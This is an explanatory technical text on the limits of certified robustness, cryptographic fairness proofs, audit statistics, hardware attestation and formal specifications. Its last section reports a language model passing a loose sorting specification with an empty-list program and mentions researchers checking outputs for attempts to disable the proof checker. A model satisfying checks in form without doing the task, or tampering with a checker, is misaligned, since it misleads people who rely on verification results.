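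The defence covers only failures that a theorem makes unavoidable, which excludes most of the failures of trivial systems in this section. The employer with 200 candidates was choosing from two groups with equal base rates, 40 qualified people in each, and could recognise the qualified people in group A. If it could also recognise them in group B, it could have picked 20 qualified people from each group and met both demographic parity and equalized odds. No theorem required the classifier of Kearns and colleagues to reject every black woman. The neighbour who learned a patient's diagnosis from a 5-anonymous release knew only her age, her district and that she was in the data, far less than the specially constructed hint in Dwork's proof provides. A certifier who cites an impossibility theorem should therefore be able to show that the missing protection conflicts with something the system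 has to do.

Certifying one part of fairness or privacy also does not justify calling a system "fair" or "private". ProPublica and Northpointe were both describing real features of the same scores, and each feature can be stated without the word "fair". A judge would have learned more from "calibrated within each racial group, with a higher false-positive rate for black defendants" than from a certificate of fairness or a finding of bias. Cohen and Nissim are similarly careful to call their condition "security against predicate singling out" and not "anonymity". Differential privacy also needs its full name, because a table of average heights can satisfy the definition for everyone whose data it uses and still let an observer estimate Terry Gross's height to within a fraction of an inch. If the table were certified only as "private", she would have good reason to think that no one could use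 it to do this.

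## Experiments on classifiers certified as robust

Changes to a photograph that are too slight for people to notice can make an image classifier misclassify it. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, and a robust classifier still classifies it correctly. Researchers have built classifiers with proofs of robustness and then tested what the proofs guarantee, sometimes by asking people what they see in the pictures.

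### An unchanged answer within a fixed distance

An adversarial example, broadly defined, is any input that an attacker designs to make a model answer wrongly. Checking a model against this definition requires the right answer for every altered image, which only people can supply. Researchers therefore usually use a narrower definition, in which the attacker can change an image only up to a fixed distance, measured in pixel values. They call the model robust on that image if its answer stays the same for every such change. This definition assumes that changes this small never alter the right answer.

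It suits a verifier because it mentions only the model's answers and a distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain one way to use it. A network gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the developer has built the network so that its scores change at most L times as fast as its input (L is the Lipschitz constant), the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

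r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

With a lead of 1 and L = 1, r is 0.71. Running the network once gives the certified radius, and nobody has to look at the image or know whether the answer is right.

A classifier that gives every image the same label meets this definition at any radius. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call it "trivially perturbation-robust". Researchers guard against this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which its answer provably stays the same within a given distance. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a classifier that always answers "1" would have a certified accuracy of only 11.35% at every radius, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are 1s.

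Certified accuracy uses the label of the original image. If a change within the permitted distance turns a 3 into a 5, the model must still classify the image as a 3 to count as robust.

### Digits that change within the certified distance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a model that other researchers had published with 87% certified accuracy on MNIST for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and looked for changes within that limit that would alter the digit people saw.

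Their automatic method started from 100 random test images. For each one, it rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training images of other digits and searched them for a close match. It then moved each pixel of the original towards the match by at most 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Neither method used the certified model.

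Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original. The labellers were reliable on unaltered digits. They were unanimous on 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| | Altered automatically | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
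| Images | 100 | 50 |
| People agreed on a different digit | 37% | 88% |
| Model's answer matched the human label | 63% | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%. With ten digits, 12% is about what guessing would achieve. The model almost never changed its answer, and it gave the automatically altered images their original label 96% of the time. It was therefore right only when people still saw the original digit. The proof is correct, but if an image is covered by the certificate and a change within the limit makes people see a different digit, the proof guarantees that the model will misread the altered image.

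Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that shows how a model can tolerate such large changes. It first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the threshold. But a person can easily see a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, and that stroke may turn a 1 into a 4.

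Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. A model with 60% accuracy against conventional attacks of the same size did so only 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models to withstand increasingly large changes, and those trained for larger changes agreed with people less often. These results don't justify leaving models undefended, because conventional attacks of this size reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero.

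The 12% result shows that the assumption behind the definition is false for this dataset and this distance. It does not estimate accuracy in everyday use, because a researcher made the images specifically to change what people saw.

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and many researchers considered it nearly solved. The error they were looking for appears only in models that resist large changes, and no such models existed for photographs, which are more complex.

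### Why no simple distance matches human judgement

Tramèr and colleagues show that it is hard to remedy this with a better distance. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for any image, every image of the same class is closer to it than every image of a different class. They prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

Anyone with an aligned distance can build a perfect classifier by keeping one labelled example of each digit and giving any new image the label of the nearest example. This classifier never errs because an image is always closer to an example of its own digit than to an example of any other. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it does not.

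Any fixed limit causes errors or leaves room for them when the distance is misaligned. Let r* be the size of the smallest change that alters the true class of a particular image. A model that is robust only up to r* may still misclassify the image after larger changes that leave the digit as it was, while a model that is robust beyond r* must misclassify some images whose digit has really changed.

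The lemma rules out any distance formula that could stand in for the whole requirement, but not every useful certificate based on distance. Alignment is demanding because it compares all images of a class, however different they look. A certificate with a small radius needs only the weaker assumption that nothing within that radius belongs to another class, and people can check this by trying to alter images as the researcher did with the editor.

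### Verified regions that contain no new images

The limit on how much an image may change can also be too small for a certificate to cover new images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) examines certificates for regions around images with known labels. A verifier tries to prove that the network labels every point in each region correctly. In a 2021 competition for such verifiers, the largest regions for MNIST allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05. Geng and colleagues found that any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by considerably more than that in at least one pixel, so verifying the regions around all the training images would cover none of the test images.

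Larger regions would not solve this. In one example, a test image of a 1 is further from its nearest training image than an adversarial example is, and the network mistakes the adversarial example for an 8. Any region of this shape around that training image that was large enough to include the test image would also include the adversarial example, so the proof would fail.

The limit of 0.4 was too large and 0.05 too small because the size of a pixel change is a poor guide to whether the digit has changed. Two people's 1s can differ sharply in a few pixels where the strokes don't overlap, while a faint extra stroke can turn one digit into another. Regions around labelled images guarantee correct answers, but they contain almost none of the images that anyone will submit. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating a radius for each new image as it arrives, as randomized smoothing does.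 But nobody has labelled the new image, so this radius guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

### Specifications taken from the network's own neurons

Geng and colleagues propose to define the region by which neurons in the network are active. A neuron in the networks they study is active when its output is above zero. For each digit, they list the neurons that are active for at least 99% of its training images and those that are inactive for at least 99%. This list is the digit's activation pattern, and an input follows it if every listed neuron is in its listed state, regardless of the other neurons. For the digit 1, the verification program Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1.

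The pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract presents this as a figure for MNIST, but it covers only the digit 1. Across all ten digits, 78% of test images follow the pattern for their own label. If the threshold is set so that the list includes only neurons that behave alike for all the training images, 99% of the test images of a 1 follow the pattern, but so do adversarial examples that the network labels as something else.

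An activation pattern is an implementation-derived property, since it comes from the network that the verifier then checks. If someone swapped the labels of the 1s and 7s throughout the training data, the network would learn the swapped labels, the patterns would come from the same data, and the proof could still succeed. The proof shows that one part of the network's behaviour is consistent with another, which can be true even if the network is consistently wrong.

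The method is not entirely circular, because the proof can fail, as it did for the looser pattern, and because the coverage figures depend on labels that people gave to images the network had not trained on. In the example of swapped labels, the assessor would notice that almost no correctly labelled 1s followed the pattern for 1. The test images therefore connect the specification to what people want, but they are ordinary digits. At the 99% threshold, 24 of them follow the pattern for a digit other than their label; Geng and colleagues attribute such cases to images that people would also find ambiguous. A harder test would use images like those altered by hand in the earlier experiment, to see whether a 3 that people now read as a 5 still follows the pattern for 3.

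*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, notes that developers turn to machine learning because they cannot write down a precise definition of a class, but formal verification needs one. The paper proposes learning the definition as well, and dropping from each pattern the neurons that the proof does not need. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, regions around three reference points covered about 4% of the situations that call for a gentle left turn. A pattern learned from all those situations covered 26%, and a shortened one covered 32%. The group could not formally verify patterns for VGG-19, an image network from 2014.

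### Verified regions for text

Choosing a region is harder for text, because most points in the space that a verifier examines correspond to no sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied a classifier that detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Proposed laws would require the chatbot to answer this question truthfully. One program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier draws a region around each of 3,400 such questions and tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the region as a question of this kind.

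To see whether the regions would be useful, the researchers made 144,500 variants of the questions by adding typing errors and by deleting, repeating or reordering words, among other changes. They then counted how many variants fell inside any region.

| Region around each question | Regions verified | Variants inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| Cube extending 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% |
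| Cube extending 0.05 in each direction | 0% | 38.47% |
| Box fitted around the question and several variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |

On a second dataset, of medical queries, the verifier succeeded for 97.86% of the smallest cubes, but those cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", and reporting only the success rate would make the least useful regions look best.

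A stronger verifier and a network trained specifically for the fitted boxes made them more practical, together raising their success rate from 1.80% to 45%. But the coverage figure of 47.67% is probably too high. It includes variants in boxes where the verifier failed, and the researchers generated many of the variants with the same kinds of alteration they had used to fit the boxes. Real users' questions may differ more.

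A verified region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. When the researchers asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one of its suggestions was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding fell inside a verified region, the network would be guaranteed to misclassify it, just as the MNIST model was guaranteed to misclassify altered digits. The proof covers only the small network and assumes that the embedding program places sentences with similar meanings close together.

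### What a radius tells someone using the system

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness may currently offer more "security theater" than security. Researchers often describe a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That is accurate in an experiment, where they know the image is genuine and the model has labelled it correctly, but someone operating the system knows neither. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and its radius may then be the distance back to the right answer. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate alone gives no information about whether an input has been attacked.

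The operator does learn something if there is a known limit on how far an attacker can change an image. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5 and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original must lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same answer, and the attack, if there was one, did not change the answer. The operator still doesn't know whether the answer is right. In most applications it is also hard to see where a reliable limit would come from, since an attacker can rotate the image or make changes that are small under a different distance measure.

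Cullen and colleagues calculate how much protection is lost when the attacker uses a different measure of distance. For an input of d numbers, a certified Euclidean radius of r guarantees protection against changes to every number at once only if each changes by at most r/√d. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is 388. A radius of 1.5 therefore guarantees protection against changes of only 0.0039 in every pixel, about one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

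Practitioners also lack information about what a radius means for their own data. A radius of 2 might include every other image in one dataset and none in another. It is also hard to compare how much computation different methods need, because the main competition covers only some of them. Cullen and colleagues consider the objections that partial protection is better than none and that the present audience is technical. They accept that a certificate can improve security, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and less likely to take other precautions. Their mathematical points are sound. Their prediction about users is plausible, but they present no measurements of what users believe and call for research on it.

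A certificate can also be false. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, but there were more adversarial examples within the stated distance than that figure allows. Such errors can come from a common procedure for estimating L, which approaches the true value from below. If the developer stops it early, the estimate of L is too small and the radius is too large. Better code can correct this, but it would not have helped the MNIST model whose proof was correct.

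### From small images to current models

Researchers still test certification mainly on standard image collections. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends one approach to networks with billions of parameters and compares it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) still used ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, for its certified models. The hybrid method with the ImageNet result above labels 85.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its certified accuracy is 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at a radius of 2.

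These radii are small enough that the problem found on MNIST should usually be less severe. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean size of 19, but they warn that a much smaller change can hide a small object. Changes within the limits commonly used for colour images may also alter what people see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images. People also failed to classify many of the altered images that the model got wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 that made people see a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Both papers concern robustness measured by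 attacks, but a proof with the same limits would make the same doubtful assumption that changes this small never alter an image's correct label.

The experiments on MNIST show that a classifier can be correctly proven robust and still agree with people at a rate near chance. Neither that conclusion nor the lemma about distance depends on the size of the model. The percentages depend on the dataset, the limit and how the researchers altered the images, so they cannot predict how often a certificate for a modern system would mislead anyone.

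There are hardly any certified language models to test yet. Language models are built on transformers, whose attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so no fixed L limits how fast their output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of the older image networks. Some researchers have replaced the attention layers with versions that do have such a limit, and others have certified text classifiers against a fixed number of edits to the input. A region defined by number of edits has the advantage of containing only actual strings of text, but inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

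## What cryptographic proofs of accuracy and fairness establish

Checking a robustness certificate requires the network's weights. Companies that score borrowers or job applicants often keep their models secret, so a customer or regulator cannot do this check. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that its model has a stated property without revealing the model.

### How a provider proves something about a hidden model

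*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) combines zero-knowledge proofs with an older cryptographic tool, the commitment. A commitment is a string computed from the model's weights. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the provider cannot later find different weights that match it.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The parties agree on a public condition, written as a calculation that returns 1 for a model with the property and 0 for any other model.
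3. The provider runs the calculation on the hidden weights and produces a proof that the committed weights return 1.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment and the condition.

An honest provider whose model meets the condition can always produce a valid proof, while a dishonest provider whose model does not meet it has only a negligible chance of producing one. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights, though in practice it usually has to know the number and size of the network's layers. The provider can also prove that each later decision came from the committed model, which prevents it from showing auditors one model and using another on customers.

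The proof establishes only that the hidden model meets the specification, which may not capture the requirement. A provider could prove with equal rigor that the model's weights add up to less than a million, a property that has no bearing on accuracy or fairness. The choice of specification matters more when the weights are secret, because outsiders who find it too weak cannot check the weights against a stricter one.

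Designers also look for conditions that need few operations, because the time needed to produce a proof grows with the complexity of the condition. Producing a proof already takes far longer than running the same calculation openly.

### Fairness around one applicant

FairProof gives each customer a personal certificate. Let u stand for a person's ordinary features and s for the sensitive ones, such as sex. For an applicant with features (u\*, s\*), the model f is fair within radius ε if

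f(u, s) = f(u\*, s\*) for every s and every u with ‖u − u\*‖ ≤ ε.

This is a version of the rule that similar people should be treated similarly. Two people count as similar if their non-sensitive features are close in Euclidean distance, even if their sensitive features differ.

The condition takes little computation to prove because it is nearly the same as robustness. The algorithm sets the sensitive features to each possible value in turn, finds how far the ordinary features can move before the decision changes, and reports the smallest of these distances. This distance equals ε only if the model also gives the applicant the same answer for every sensitive value. If the answers differ, the condition fails at distance zero, so a proof must also compare them. The networks divide the space of inputs into flat-sided regions and behave linearly inside each one. The search starts in the applicant's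 region and works outwards, and the proof covers only the regions it visits.

Yadav and colleagues further reduce the computation by measuring the distance to the whole plane that contains a region's side, rather than to the side itself. The reported radius may therefore be smaller than the true one but never larger, which shows that a property can be adapted to the proof method without misleading anyone.

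On a dataset of German loan applications, a proof took 1.17 minutes per person on average and occupied 43.5 kilobytes. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 applicants would take about 19 hours without parallel processing. The networks had only two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each.

A rejected applicant with a certificate of this kind learns that being of a different sex, even combined with small changes in other features, would not have altered the decision. This is useful, but the certificate does not cover whether the decision was correct or how often the model selects members of each group. A model that redlines can pass, because where someone lives counts as an ordinary feature. If a lender decides only by which side of a line people live on, a rejected applicant three kilometres beyond the line would receive a certificate with a radius of three kilometres, and people further away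 would receive certificates with larger radii. As with robustness, a model that rejects everybody passes at any radius.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether the radius distinguishes fair models from unfair ones. They trained some networks with more regularization than others and treated the more regularized ones as fairer, citing earlier research that linked overfitting to unfairness. These networks had larger radii. This is weak evidence, because regularization tends to make a network's outputs change less abruptly, which would probably enlarge the radius even if no group were treated better.

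### A fairness score computed without any decisions

In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) set out to certify the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates. Proving the gap directly requires proving every prediction on a dataset, so they instead calculate a score from the model's weights and a few facts about the population.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to get z, and converts z to an output σ(z) between 0 and 1. The score is

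B = ¼ · |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ · Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ.

Here δᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages for feature i, and Δᵢ is the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average. The first term reflects the difference between the groups' average values of z, and the second accounts for variation within each group. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of σ, and the factor ½ is twice that slope because both groups vary.

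The calculation needs no predictions, so the time it takes does not depend on the number of people. For a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, which has 45,222 income records, the proof took 3 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for proving all the predictions.

For a neural network, the score applies a similar bound to each layer in turn. It uses the layer's spectral norm, the most that the layer can stretch an input. Computing this norm inside a proof takes on the order of F³ operations for a layer with F inputs and F outputs. Zhang and colleagues let the provider compute it outside the proof and then prove that the answer is right, which takes on the order of F² operations. On a laptop, they produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The proof was about 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check. They cite an estimate of 115 days for a slightly smaller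 network under OATH, an earlier system that proves a sample of predictions.

The score is a sound upper bound on the difference between the two groups' average outputs. Zhang and colleagues equate this difference with the demographic parity gap, which would be correct if a lender approved each applicant at random, with the model's output as the probability of approval. Lenders normally approve everyone above a cut-off, and the score is then no longer an upper bound on the demographic parity gap.

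Suppose a model has one feature, which is +1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. With a weight of 4, the outputs are 98% for group A and 2% for group B, and the score is 2. With a weight of 0.04, the outputs are 51% and 49%, and the score is 0.02. In both cases, a lender with a cut-off of 50% would approve all of group A and none of group B. The true gap is therefore 100 percentage points, but the second score, which is supposed to be an upper bound on the gap, is equivalent to 2 points. In general, dividing all the weights of such a model by 100 divides its score by 100 without changing any decisions at that cut-off. A developer could do this deliberately, but ordinary regularization also shrinks weights.

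The published scores, by contrast, are far too large to guarantee anything. For each model type and dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with different degrees of fairness. The table gives six of the 18 results.

| Dataset and model | Measured gap | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression, least fair | 0.192 | 10.32 | 83.16% |
| Adult, logistic regression, fairest | 0.048 | 1.17 | 78.80% |
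| German credit, neural network, least fair | 0.087 | 2,021.59 | 75.00% |
| German credit, neural network, fairest | 0.014 | 301.22 | 71.00% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, least fair | 0.232 | 8.08 | 66.02% |
| COMPAS, neural network, fairest | 0.000 | 9.95 | 52.24% |

All 18 scores exceed 1, the largest possible gap. A certificate that the gap is at most 1.17 is therefore vacuous, since it would be true of any model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose, although the bounds are much tighter than those from the earlier method they build on. They suggest using the score to compare models, either by adjusting it for network size or by comparing it with published reference scores for each design.

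Within each set of three models, the score fell as the gap fell. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the training methods that made the models fairer were inspired by the terms of the formula. The score is a poor guide across different kinds of model. The fairest German credit network scored 301 with a gap of 1.4 points, while a COMPAS model scored 8 with a gap of 23 points. Neither suggested adjustment would stop a developer from lowering the score by shrinking the weights.

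An advantage of this approach over testing on a dataset is that the bound on average outputs holds for any population with the same δ and Δ. But Δ depends on the most extreme person in the population, so a single very high income could make the score enormous, and published statistics usually give averages rather than extremes. In the experiments, δ and Δ both came from the datasets.

### A selection rate on a fixed dataset

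A provider can also prove the gap directly for a particular list of people. If the model selects k_a of the n_a people in one group and k_b of the n_b people in the other, the condition is

|k_a/n_a − k_b/n_b| ≤ τ,

where τ is the largest gap allowed. For accuracy, the provider proves the number of correct answers in the same way.

This condition is easy to state and check because the list is finite, so the proof needs only the predictions and some counting. It also depends on the model's actual decisions, so shrinking the weights doesn't affect it. As with demographic parity in general, trivial models can satisfy it, such as one that selects everyone.

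The computing time goes into proving each prediction. For the small networks tested by Zhang and colleagues, proving every prediction took between 0.9 and 40 seconds. Speed is therefore a weak reason to settle for the score on models of that size, but a strong one on large models. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters, so proving 1,000 answers would take more than ten days. OATH reduces the time needed by proving about 7,600 predictions instead of the million that a full check would require.

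The proof establishes the rate only for the people on the list, but most readers of a certificate will want to know the rate for everyone the model will be used on.

### From an audit sample to a population

If the people on the list are an independent random sample, statistics can bridge this gap. Let p be the true rate in the population and p̂ the rate measured on n cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives

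Pr[|p̂ − p| > t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 1,000 cases, t is 0.043, so the measured rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate. With 100 cases from a subgroup, the margin is about 13.6 points. For the difference between two groups of 100, the same inequality gives a margin of about 19.2 points, so a measured gap of 5 points is compatible with a true gap of 24. A one-point margin for a single rate would require about 18,400 cases.

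These margins are conservative because the inequality holds whatever the true rate is. The usual normal approximation gives margins of at most 3.1 points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 for 100. Even so, small datasets cannot reliably show small differences. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their German credit models on 300 people. If the two groups had been equal in size, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of nearly 16 points for the gap between them, many times the 1.4 points measured for the fairest network. A zero-knowledge proof would establish that the gap was 1.4 points on those 300 people, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the gap in the population.

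The calculation also assumes that the model does not depend on the audit sample. If the provider knew the sample while building the model, the inequality does not apply and a larger sample may not help. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model certified as more than 99% accurate on audit data can score under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. Sampling error could not plausibly explain such a difference, even with only 100 cases. The cryptography worked as intended, but the certified property covered only the audit dataset. According to the paper, most existing security definitions for this kind of certification have the same limitation.

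### Defining the property over the population

The remedy has two parts: a property that refers to the population, and audit data that are independent of the model. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, provide a suitable definition. Let D be the population from which cases come, M the model, and φ a rule that returns 1 when an output has some feature, such as being wrong. The claim that the rate is σ, with a tolerance of ε, is

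|Pr[φ(X, M(X)) = 1] − σ| ≤ ε, for X drawn from D.

To keep the audit data independent of the model, the provider has to finalize the model before anyone draws the sample. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the weights first would prevent the provider from changing the model to suit the sample. For audits that use computer-generated cases, Couteau and colleagues suggest that a public random value, such as a future lottery result, should determine the cases so that neither side can choose convenient ones.

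With this order, a hidden model that answers 95% of 1,000 fresh cases correctly can be certified, at 95% confidence, as at least 90.7% accurate in the population. The same sample can be used to check several properties. Checking 20 rates at once, with 95% confidence that all the margins hold, widens each margin only from 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points. But a developer who has seen the sample can tune the next version of the model to it, so each new version needs a new sample as well as a new certificate.

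### Sharing the work between owner and auditor

Couteau and colleagues observe that researchers in verifiable machine learning have mostly proved that a calculation was done as stated, and have seldom proved statistical guarantees about the model. Their interactive proofs are meant to prove such guarantees. The model's owner, whom the auditor does not trust, does most of the work of evaluating outputs, which can be expensive if people have to judge them.

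In the simplest version, the auditor draws a sample and the owner reports the result for every case. The auditor confirms that the results add up to the claimed rate, then re-evaluates a few cases chosen at random. If the owner has misstated the sample's rate by five percentage points, at least 5% of the reported results must be false, and sixty random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Detecting an error of size g requires the owner to evaluate on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/g. For g = 0.01, that is 10,000 cases for the owner and 100 for the auditor, before multiplying by constants that depend on the required confidence.

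The same method covers accuracy, calibration, the rate of harmful outputs and several fairness conditions. Demographic parity requires four rates, two for each group: the share of the population in the group, and the share that is both in the group and selected. The method can tolerate some disagreement between the owner's judges and the auditor's. If they disagree on 3% of outputs, it still works for errors larger than about 6 points.

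However, the auditor must still collect the sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that auditing a real population generally requires on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, no matter how much the owner helps. With generated data, the auditor needs to generate only the cases it checks, but the certificate then describes the generated population. If the real and generated populations differ by at most 2 percentage points in the probability of any event, an overall rate can be wrong by at most 2 points. But for a group that makes up 10% of the generated data, the paper's bound on the error in that group's selection rate is 50 points. A certificate of fairness to a minority could therefore be nearly useless even if the generator is accurate overall.

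These results are theorems about how many cases each side needs, and the paper presents no working audit system. Under the definition, people still have to specify the population, supply reliable labels and decide what counts as harmful.

### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can provide evidence that a calculation was run correctly without a cryptographic proof of every step. They run the program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer cannot interfere with. The processor then signs a statement of which program ran and what it produced. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip.

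*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses hardware attestation to support the claims that developers make in model cards, short documents describing a model's training and performance. To attest accuracy, the hardware signs a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the model together with a fingerprint of the test data and the measured accuracy. A fairness attestation replaces the accuracy with a figure such as the demographic parity gap. Other attestations link a model to its training dataset and procedure, or an output to the model and input that produced it. Attesting accuracy added at most 0.35% to the running time.

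*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models that run partly on graphics processors. An evaluation attestation states that a given model, with a given program for splitting text into tokens, obtained a given score on a given test set. Evaluating a model with 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, took eight to nine minutes including attestation. Across the models and tests in the paper, attestation added between 0.13% and 11.24% to the evaluation time. The scheme does not cover physical attacks on the hardware, or attacks that infer secret keys from side effects such as timing.

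Hardware attestation makes direct measurement practical for models that are too large for most zero-knowledge proofs, but the certified property is still a score on a fixed dataset. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differentially private training, where an attestation confirms that the developer ran the training program, but not that the program is free of bugs or achieves the stated privacy.

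They rely on an outside certifier to vouch that the test data are suitable. That helps with quality, but the developer may still have had access to a respected public test during training, and the fingerprint does not rule this out. Duddu and colleagues say their system can attest any property that a developer can express in Python, so a provider could in principle use the hardware to attest that no test case appeared in the training data, or that the program drew the test sample only after recording the model's fingerprint.

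## Experiments on specifications written from the code they check

Program verification tries to prove that a program is correct, which hardware attestation cannot do. It needs a specification in two parts: a precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. For a function f with precondition P and postcondition Q, the claim to prove is

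P(x) ⟹ Q(x, f(x)) for every input x.

A function that finds the largest number in a list might have the precondition that the list is not empty, and the postcondition that the output is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it. A verifier is software that tries to prove that code meets its specification. It derives smaller logical statements from the code and the specification and passes them to an automatic solver, as Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*. If the solver proves them all, the program meets its specification on every input.

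The proof gets easier as the postcondition allows more outputs or the precondition allows fewer inputs. A postcondition that every output meets is vacuous, as is a precondition that no input meets, because any program would pass.

Writing specifications by hand is slow. Fan and colleagues cite four person-years of expert work to verify the authorization engine of Amazon Web Services. Researchers have therefore asked language models to write specifications, often by showing them the finished code. A model that sees the code may write an implementation-derived property, which describes what the code does instead of what it is supposed to do.

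### A sorting task that an empty list solves

A specification can also be too loose when nobody has copied it from code. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. One task was to sort a list of whole numbers and remove the duplicates, so that [5, 3, 5, 2] becomes [2, 3, 5]. For an input list l and a result r, the specification has two conditions:

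1. For every number x, x is in r if and only if x is in l and r contains x exactly once.
2. r is in ascending order.

A model wrote a function that returns an empty list for every input, and the proof checker Lean accepted the model's proof. The table shows the steps in checking the first condition for l = [5, 3, 5, 2] and an empty r.

| x | Is x in r? | Is x in l? | Does r contain x exactly once? | Condition 1 |
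|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Holds, since both sides are false |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Holds, since both sides are false |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Holds, since both sides are false |
| 7 | No | No | No | Holds, since both sides are false |

The second condition holds because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order.

The "if and only if" does not guarantee that every number in l appears in r, though whoever wrote the specification probably expected it to. One direction of the condition adds nothing, because a number that r contains exactly once is in r by definition. The other direction requires only that every number in r comes from l and appears once. For this input, eight lists meet both conditions, one for each subset of {2, 3, 5}, and seven of them are wrong. Adding the clause "every number in l is also in r" would leave only [2, 3, 5].

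The model had not cheated. It could not edit the specification, and Bursuc and colleagues checked its output for attempts to disable the proof checker. The task file includes a worked example in a comment, and running the program on that example would have exposed the problem.

Another specification in the benchmark is for convolution, an operation from signal processing that combines two lists of numbers. It requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length would satisfy it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of programming language and data source. Roughly 9% of the specifications they inspected were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably less common in the whole benchmark than among the solved tasks.

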